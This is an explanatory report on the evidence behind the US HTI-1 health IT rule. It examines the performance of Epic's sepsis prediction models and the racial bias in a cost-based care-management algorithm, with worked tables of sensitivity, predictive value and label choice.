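# Evidence on flawed clinical algorithms behind HTI-1, the US health IT transparency rule

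## What did HTI-1 require, and what evidence did ONC give for it?

HTI-1 is a US federal regulation on health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, proposed it on 18 April 2023 in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, and published the final text there on 9 January 2024. Much of the rule covers technical standards for exchanging health data, but one part required makers of certified record software to disclose how they had built and tested the predictive tools in their products. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to join some federal payment programmes. ONC assumed, based on survey data, that 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals and 80% of clinical practice sites use it.

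ONC cited both of the studies that accounts of HTI-1 commonly give as the reasons for the rule. It used each to support particular claims, in a discussion with about seventy footnotes, some of them to work favourable to clinical algorithms. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, found that a model from Epic, a large US supplier of record software, missed most cases of sepsis at one health system. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, found that an algorithm for choosing patients for extra care favoured White patients over equally ill Black patients. HTI-1's disclosure duties applied from the start of 2025, and ONC's HTI-5 rule of October 2026 removes them.

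### How a prediction reaches a clinician

A hospital's record software holds each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and diagnoses. A clinical prediction model is a formula, fitted to the records of past patients, that turns some of those entries into a number, such as the risk that a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). The software recalculates the number as new entries arrive, and displays it in the patient's chart or alerts a nurse or doctor when it passes a set threshold. Record software therefore both supplies the data used to train models and delivers their output. Clinicians do not see some models at work. ONC's examples include models that prompt prior authorisation or recommend double-booking certain patients.

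The terms below recur in the evidence. The examples use an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom develop sepsis. A model flags 200 of the patients, and 60 of those develop sepsis.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | 60 of 200, or 30% |
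| AUC | Probability that a random patient with the condition scores above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | The septic patient scores higher in 80 of 100 random pairs: 0.80 |
| Calibration | How closely predicted risks match observed rates | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should develop sepsis; if 5 do, the model overstates the risk |
| External validation | A test on patients from another place or period than those used in development | AUC is 0.85 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.70 at a hospital elsewhere |
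| Label | The outcome a model learns to predict | In a model of health costs, a patient whose care cost $9,000 has the label 9,000, however ill the patient was |

PPV depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the same model moves to a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and it separates the sick from the well as accurately as before. It now catches 12 of the 20 and raises about 152 false alarms, so PPV falls from 30% to about 7%. Sensitivity depends on the threshold, and a hospital can always raise sensitivity by flagging more patients, but this also produces more false alarms. AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a nurse cannot use it to work out how many alerts will be false.

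### What developers had to disclose

ONC had set conditions for decision support since 2010. Under the version that HTI-1 replaced, software had to show users four facts about each intervention: the citation behind it, its developer, its funding source, and its release and revision dates. These facts suit an alert written from a published guideline, but they are of little help in judging a model fitted to past records, which may have no guideline to cite. A buyer of such a model needs to know which patients the records came from and how well the model performed on other patients.

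HTI-1 gave such models their own category, the predictive decision support intervention (predictive DSI). According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT membership body, the category covers technology that supports decisions by deriving relationships from training or example data and using them to produce an output, such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. Both a simple regression fitted to patient records and a neural network qualify. A reminder that follows a guideline on when to schedule a follow-up visit falls under a separate category, "evidence-based" decision support. ONC required 13 items of information for that category, nine of them about the use of data such as race, sex, language and social circumstances.

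For predictive decision support interventions (DSIs), HTI-1 listed 31 items that ONC called source attributes. Elsewhere, such a list is often called a model card. The regulation text in the Federal Register arranges the attributes in nine groups.

| Group | Items | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; funding source; the value the tool produces; whether that value is a prediction, a recommendation or another type of output |
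| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; role in the decision (for example, whether the tool informs or replaces clinical management) |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Criteria for including and excluding training data; use of race, sex and similar variables as inputs; demographic representativeness; relevance of the training data to the intended setting |
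| Fairness process | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; approaches to managing or reducing bias |
| External validation process | 4 | Source or setting of the outside data; who ran the test; demographic representativeness of the data; how the test worked |
| Measures of performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in outside data; references to studies of the tool's effect on outcomes |
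| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How and how often the developer monitors validity, and fairness; validity and fairness in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding a problem |

Developers could leave 11 of the 31 items empty, as long as the software indicated that the information was not available. These include everything on the external validation process, the results in outside data, the references to studies of outcomes, and the results in local data. So a developer that had tested a model only on data from the same source as its training data could comply by reporting those results and marking the rest as missing. ONC intended this, and described it as a balance between prescription and voluntary participation, in which every developer should be able to supply the core items and had to supply the others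 only if the information existed. The regulation's text also doesn't specify a statistic for "validity" or "fairness", so developers had to choose between measures such as AUC and PPV.

The descriptions had to be complete, current and in plain language, but the software did not have to show them to anyone beyond "a limited set of identified users". Those users could also edit the descriptions and add new ones. ONC said that the rule did not require anyone to read them, but that some users might have their own duties under anti-discrimination law.

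Besides disclosure, HTI-1 required developers to manage the risks of each tool. They had to analyse risks relating to its validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to mitigate the risks they found. They also had to maintain governance policies, including policies on how they acquire, manage and use data. They had to review their risk documentation every year.

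The final rule applied these duties to fewer tools than ONC had proposed. In 2023 ONC proposed covering any predictive DSI that certified software "enables or interfaces with", which could include models made by other companies or by hospitals. Some commenters questioned whether ONC had authority over software outside the certification programme. In the final rule, the duties to supply information and manage risk applied to tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of" its certified product. For a model that a hospital built or bought elsewhere, the certified software had to provide a place to record the source attributes, but the rule did not require the hospital or the outside vendor to fill it in.

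ONC set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, and left users to decide "based on their own judgment" whether a predictive tool was good enough. It wanted these tools to be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES), and it defined each term. For instance, a valid tool is one shown to estimate its target accurately in both internal and external data, and an effective one has shown meaningful benefit in real-world conditions. In the proposed rule, ONC explained that industry groups were still working toward consensus on how to measure such qualities. In the accompanying impact analysis, also in the Federal Register (2023), it added that performance standards would impose a substantially higher burden. ONC also considered a voluntary public database, but rejected it because developers with poor results would have little reason to take part.

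Developers had until 31 December 2024 to move to the new criterion. The old one expired the next day.

### The studies ONC cited

In the final rule, ONC referred readers to the proposed rule for an account of what can go wrong with predictive models. In the proposed rule, ONC borrowed the concept of "model risk" from bank regulators, meaning the potential for harm from output that is wrong or misused. Such harm can arise when a model contains errors or when a sound model is used in a setting it does not suit.

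Bias is the first danger that ONC discussed at length, and the main example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues. ONC cited their paper once, with several other works, for a definition of bias, and again for its findings on a widely used algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores than White patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions. The scores differed because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict costs. ONC wrote that use of the model "may have led" users to select far more White than Black patients of similar health.

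ONC cited Wong and colleagues a few pages later, for a different claim. It argued that hospitals make widespread use of models whose predictions are often wrong, and gave as an example the "relatively poor performance" of a sepsis model in external validation. It did not name Epic in that passage. It also cited an investigation by the news site STAT into how shifts in patient data degrade hospital algorithms, and a paper reporting 158 external validations of 104 cardiovascular prediction models. That last paper is the broadest evidence ONC cited for this point, since the sepsis study covers a single product.

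ONC also cited *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2020 paper by Darshali Vyas and colleagues. The paper examines "race correction", the practice of adjusting the result of a clinical formula according to the patient's race. ONC cited it first for the general statement that the extent of bias and low validity in predictive models had only recently become clear, and again in connection with a standard equation for estimating kidney function. The second citation is relevant to a disclosure rule because ONC used this simple equation to argue that validity and fairness problems can be hard to observe even in a model that is not a black box.

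None of these works shows that buyers lack information, which is the problem ONC set out to fix. For that, ONC relied on a 2021 preprint by Lu and colleagues, who compared commonly used clinical models with fifteen published reporting guidelines and found low adherence. ONC also drew on George Akerlof's "market for lemons" theory, which holds that if buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they will not pay extra for the good ones, and the makers of good ones leave the market. To support its remedy, ONC quoted the National Academy of Medicine's 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* on the benefits of AI as the "payback" for using health IT, and on the need to report systematically on each tool's data, algorithms and performance. ONC said it aimed to help close the gap between the promise and the peril in the report's subtitle.

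Most public commenters supported the proposals, some wanted mandatory testing across patient groups, and a minority thought regulation was premature. ONC did not attribute either of the two well-known studies to a commenter in its summary of these general comments.

### The claims in the impact analysis

ONC made its strongest claim in its 2023 impact analysis. It feared that without a disclosure rule, poor information would lead to the use of inaccurate, harmful and biased models, and said that "such undesirable use is already occurring widely". The footnote cites Obermeyer and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and a 2020 case study by Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of discrimination by AI in a commercial record system. These three papers examine particular tools, so they cannot establish how common bad tools are. They better support a second statement in the same analysis,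 that some tools reach tens or hundreds of millions of people despite "crucial insufficiencies" in performance. In the corresponding part of the final rule, ONC kept the second statement, with the Obermeyer and Wong studies in the footnote, and dropped the first.

In the same pages, ONC cited evidence in favour of algorithms. Hoyt Burdick and colleagues (2020) evaluated a sepsis algorithm in several US hospitals, and ONC reported that sepsis-related deaths in hospital fell by 39.5%, length of stay by 32.3% and readmissions by 22.7%. ONC called the study a clinical trial, but the paper's title calls it "a prospective multicentre clinical outcomes evaluation". ONC then noted that the same model had performed substantially worse in a separate evaluation by Raj Topiwala and colleagues (2019), perhaps because performance varies between sites. It also cited a systematic review in which the sensitivity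 of sepsis models ranged from 64% to 98%, and the 33% sensitivity that Wong and colleagues had measured. In ONC's view, the good and bad results both supported the conclusion that buyers need figures to compare models.

ONC wrote that advanced models for identifying sepsis "are not widely used" and that older scores dominate. Two paragraphs later, it described the model that Wong and colleagues tested as recently and widely adopted. These statements are consistent only if that model does not count as advanced, and ONC did not say whether it does.

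Sepsis also accounted for much of the estimated benefit. ONC estimated that sepsis admissions cost $24 billion a year. It assumed that disclosure would lead hospitals to use better models for an additional 2% of admissions each year, that those models would be 5 percentage points more sensitive, and that each additional case caught early would cost half as much. That gives $24 billion × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5, or $12 million, in the first year of effect and $432 million over ten years. A similar calculation for hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented adds $607 million. Under other assumptions, the combined total ranged from $260 million to $3.1 billion. In the final rule, ONC estimated costs to developers at between $85 million and $678 million. The low estimate of benefit is well below the high estimate of cost, but ONC counted only two uses of prediction and expected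 benefits from others.

The sum includes nothing for false alarms. ONC acknowledged that they burden staff and lead to inappropriate treatment, but found the effect too hard to quantify. It called the 5-point gain "reasonable" given the spread between published models, and did not take the figure from a study of disclosure. The closest evidence it offered on whether hospitals would choose differently once they had the information was research on nutrition labels, which it admitted was hard to apply to clinical software.

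## How badly did the Epic Sepsis Model perform, and has it improved?

At the University of Michigan's hospitals, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Epic released a second version in 2022, which outperformed version 1 at all four health systems that ran both on the same patients. But most of version 2's alerts are still false, and in August 2025 more organisations were using version 1 than version 2.

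### The 2021 test at Michigan

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on a weighted sum of entries in their record, and is fitted to keep the weights small. Epic developed it on records from three health systems, which did not include Michigan Medicine. In the 2021 paper that ONC cited, Andrew Wong and colleagues examined the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a new score every 15 minutes.

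Doctors do not share a single definition of sepsis, so the researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met either of two standards. The first was the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The second required a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

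The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's alert threshold was a score of 6. The paper gives the number of hospital stays that reached this score, the number with sepsis and the number of sepsis cases missed, and the other cells in the table below are calculated from these by subtraction.

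| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The first column gives the sensitivity, which is 843 of 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 33%. The first row gives the PPV, which is 843 of 6,971 flagged stays, or 12%. The PPV is so low mainly because stays without sepsis outnumbered stays with it by 14 to 1. The model flagged only 17% of the stays without sepsis, but those false alarms still outnumbered all the septic stays by more than 2 to 1. Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis, the PPV would have been only 29% with the same number of false alarms. The low sensitivity is a separate failure, and a worse one for a warning system. Sepsis occurred in 5% of the stays that the model did not flag, so the risk in flagged stays was only slightly more than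 twice as high.

Many of the 843 correct flags could not have changed much, because the patients received antibiotics in time. In 183 stays, the model flagged a septic patient who did not receive antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays flagged. Those 183 stays are 7% of all septic stays, and they are the source of the widely repeated statement that the model identified only 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed. But the 7% is a share of all patients with sepsis, so it doesn't show what share of clinicians' misses the model would have caught.

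### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes a company statement that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, without the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Epic also said that the threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. Epic counted the 183 patients in the model's favour because the hospital might otherwise have missed them.

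The point about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital committee at Michigan Medicine chose the threshold, and that it lies within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed at least as many cases, and the AUC would have been the same.

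Epic also pointed to better results elsewhere. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* mentions a study of about 11,500 patients that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The study compared the periods before and after a hospital switched on the alerts, and identified sepsis cases by diagnosis codes. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, as hospitals change their procedures and diagnose milder cases.

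The disagreement about definitions is more substantial. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh argued that Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently, and that it was not the one that matters to patients. Michigan's definition also relied partly on codes, but required physical signs alongside them.

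In an accompanying editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) wanted external validation of proprietary models before wide use and asked health systems to employ data scientists who could do it, according to Fierce Healthcare. They also worried that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models, which would leave more of the responsibility with developers.

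### What went wrong with version 1

Singh's second criticism concerned timing. To train the model, Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model trained on that label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis and learns little from the cases they overlook. Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order gives the doctor little new information.

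Kamran and colleagues tested how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and varied that cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

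The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is). In 85% of hospital stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model therefore looks excellent if researchers include scores from patients already under treatment, but it does no better than chance at the stage when a warning would help most.

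The researchers also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, because there is less data early in a stay and the task is harder for any model. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that reliance on clinicians' behaviour explains part, but not all, of the drop.

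Differences between hospitals are another cause. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in very sick patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate these factors, but the pattern would help explain a poor result at a large referral centre like Michigan's.

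Version 1 did not do well at a very different kind of hospital either. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black. With the threshold again at 6, the model raised an alert in 5% of visits. Over the whole hospital encounter, it flagged 2,253 of 5,433 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 41%, and its PPV was 31%. Half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

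The main reported result is a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Its denominator oddly excludes 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside the six-hour window. The model gave an alert in the six hours before sepsis in about 10% of all 5,433 cases.

### A randomised study with a better result

The strongest evidence in favour of version 1 comes from the emergency department of MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised patients there between August and December 2019 and analysed 598 whose scores had triggered an alert. For 285 patients, the software displayed a flag in the record and notified a pharmacist. For the other 313, it recorded the alert silently.

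The paper's abstract refers only to an "early warning system", but the model was Epic's version 1. In a talk to the Ohio Hospital Association, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), the lead author described the model as Epic's penalised logistic regression with an alert threshold of 5. The study ended more than two years before Epic released version 2.

Patients with visible alerts received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, against 3.0 hours in the other group (p = 0.039). Over the following 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 (p = 0.011). A smaller share died in hospital (4.6% against 8.0%), but with 38 deaths in total the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). A similar share of patients in both groups received antibiotics, so the alerts do not seem to have caused extra prescribing.

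These results are compatible with the Michigan ones. Every patient in the trial had triggered an alert, so the trial cannot show how many cases the model missed. It also tested the alerts in combination with pharmacists, who may have been an important part of the intervention. The time between a doctor's order and the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, and pharmacists can speed up that step, while a prediction contributes little to it. Tarabichi gave similar reasons for the difference from other studies: MetroHealth restricted the model to the emergency department, judged it against a different definition of sepsis, and asked whether it helped clinicians rather than how it performed alone.

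The MetroHealth study is limited evidence because it was one trial at one site, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Still, the MetroHealth study suggests that a tool with a low AUC can be useful. Hospital staff can get some benefit from a mediocre alert if they have organised a good response to it. Epic relied on this kind of evidence after the 2024 Michigan study, when it told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that published research had shown antibiotics arriving about 40 minutes sooner.

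### Version 2

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own past patients. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed version 1, but the definition dates from 2016, two years before Epic released that version.

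*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. The team includes people from both sides of the earlier dispute, among them Singh, Tarabichi and the lead author of the 2021 study. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 to its own data. To compare the sites, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

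| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

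The AUCs are close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, whereas version 1's AUC at Michigan was not close to Epic's figures for that version. On the same patients, version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%, and version 2 beat it at every site and every threshold. Version 2 also did much better on the test that version 1 had failed badly, with an AUC still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the analysis included only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

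At Michigan, version 2 wrongly flagged about 17% of patients without sepsis, the same share as version 1 in 2021, but it caught 60% of the sepsis cases in its test sample, compared with 33% for version 1. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis (the PPV) rose only from 12% to 13%, partly because sepsis was less common in the newer sample. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different definitions and different groups of patients, but it shows how a model can improve a great deal while nurses still receive almost as many false alerts.

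The exclusions make the sensitivity look better than it would be in practice. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The authors therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. The last row of the table counts them as missed cases, which lowers the sensitivity at Michigan to 42%. Many of these patients may have been visibly ill on arrival, when no model could have given much warning, but hospitals should know that the tool can't reliably detect sepsis in them.

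The variation between sites is also a practical problem, because a hospital that adopted Emory's threshold of 37 would get a very different balance of missed cases and false alarms from one that used Michigan's 14. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. They did not study whether version 2 improves patients' outcomes. They also note that alerts may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that form part of the Sepsis-3 definition. This would inflate the model's accuracy, though recorded rates of sepsis did not change after the switch.

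In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that last difficulty by running version 2 silently. They trained the model on local data, then evaluated it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.85 under the CDC's definition and 0.94 under one based on a Medicare quality measure. The number of septic patients varied even more, from 5,832 under Sepsis-3 to 2,366 under the Medicare-based definition. A developer and a hospital can therefore report quite different but correct figures for the same model if they define sepsis differently.

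The mix of patients mattered at least as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank such patients as low risk, which raises the AUC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The patient mix matters for the four-site study too, since the typical encounter at Emory and MetroHealth, the two sites with the highest AUCs, lasted about five hours. Because the 2021 study included only admitted patients, the comparison of both versions on the same patients is a better guide to Epic's progress than the rise from 0.63 to 0.92.

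The model produces dozens of scores per patient, so its measured accuracy depends on which ones researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using version 2 without local tuning. The usual method counts only the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, or from the whole stay if the patient never develops it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

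The hourly method is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. The usual method doesn't count false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis, and patients without sepsis tend to go home quickly, which leaves less time for false alarms. When the authors simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, the AUC fell again, to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones. The drop may be smaller with a tuned model. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual scores over a 12-hour window and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, but staff at their four sites would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in that window.

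Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In May 2025, according to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, according to Epic, 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. The results from Michigan and Houston are the relevant ones for patients at hospitals still using version 1.

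## How did predicting costs produce racial bias?

The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs, and the hospital that used it had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data, and changing what the algorithm was trained to predict removed most of the gap in that data. Yet in 2024 Obermeyer told the US Senate that cost-based scores were still in use.

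### How the score selected patients

Care-management programmes give patients with complex health needs extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments, to keep chronic illness under control and prevent emergencies. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems want to give places to the patients who would benefit most. This benefit is hard to estimate, so they assume the sickest patients will benefit most and use an algorithm to find them.

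Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. They did not name it, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as part of Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. The algorithm predicted total medical spending in the next year from a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race, unlike the "race-corrected" clinical formulas that ONC also cited.

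The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received more information about them and considered whether to enrol them.

The sample was 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare. The researchers could look for the cause of any disparity, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial product, because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health and costs.

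### Were patients with equal scores equally sick?

If the risk score measures need fairly, Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. The researchers tested this by measuring health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, including systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher. These measurements are useful because a count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed.

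The researchers then simulated closing the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at that cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That result is a rise in the share of automatically selected patients who were Black. The paper's abstract describes it as a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which could be misread as the share of Black patients who were selected. The increase is also larger than an algorithm in actual use would probably achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model can only estimate in advance, and did not add sick White patients with low scores.

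### Why an accurate cost prediction was biased

The score showed little racial bias as a forecast of spending. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have found little wrong.

Black patients in the sample cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of active conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Overall, Black patients cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540 a year), but they also had more active conditions (1.9 against 1.2).

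Obermeyer and colleagues suggested several reasons for the lower spending. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Black patients are more often poor, so these problems affect them more. Discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system may also reduce the care they receive. The study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

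In an invented example, two patients each have four equally severe chronic conditions, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000.

| Invented example | Patient A (White) | Patient B (Black) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Yearly spending per condition | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Predicted and actual cost | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Selected for the programme? | Yes | No |
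| Conditions needed to qualify | 4 | 5 |

Both predictions are correct, but B would need a fifth condition to get the help A gets with four. The model can produce this result without data on either patient's race, because B's past claims already show fewer specialist visits and lower bills. A more accurate cost model would not help B, because B's care does cost less.

### What happened when the researchers changed the label

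To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, in data not used for training.

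| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The 26.7% is a better guide to what a real model could do than the simulated 46.5%, because this model had to predict health from the previous year's data.

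The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for much less total spending than those selected by the total-cost model, but almost as much avoidable spending. Avoidable spending matters most to a hospital trying to save money because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, so this is the spending it might reduce.

After the researchers finished their analysis, they contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

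### Was the model at fault, or its use?

Optum accepted that the model predicted cost, but a company statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* called both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum said that the cost prediction was one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. According to GovTech, the company also said that Impact Pro used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care.

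In a letter of 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, even though it predicted costs accurately.

Others put more of the responsibility on hospitals. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard asked whether the problem was "the tool or how the tool was used". She pointed out that the study covered one medical centre and that good practice was to combine cost with other information.

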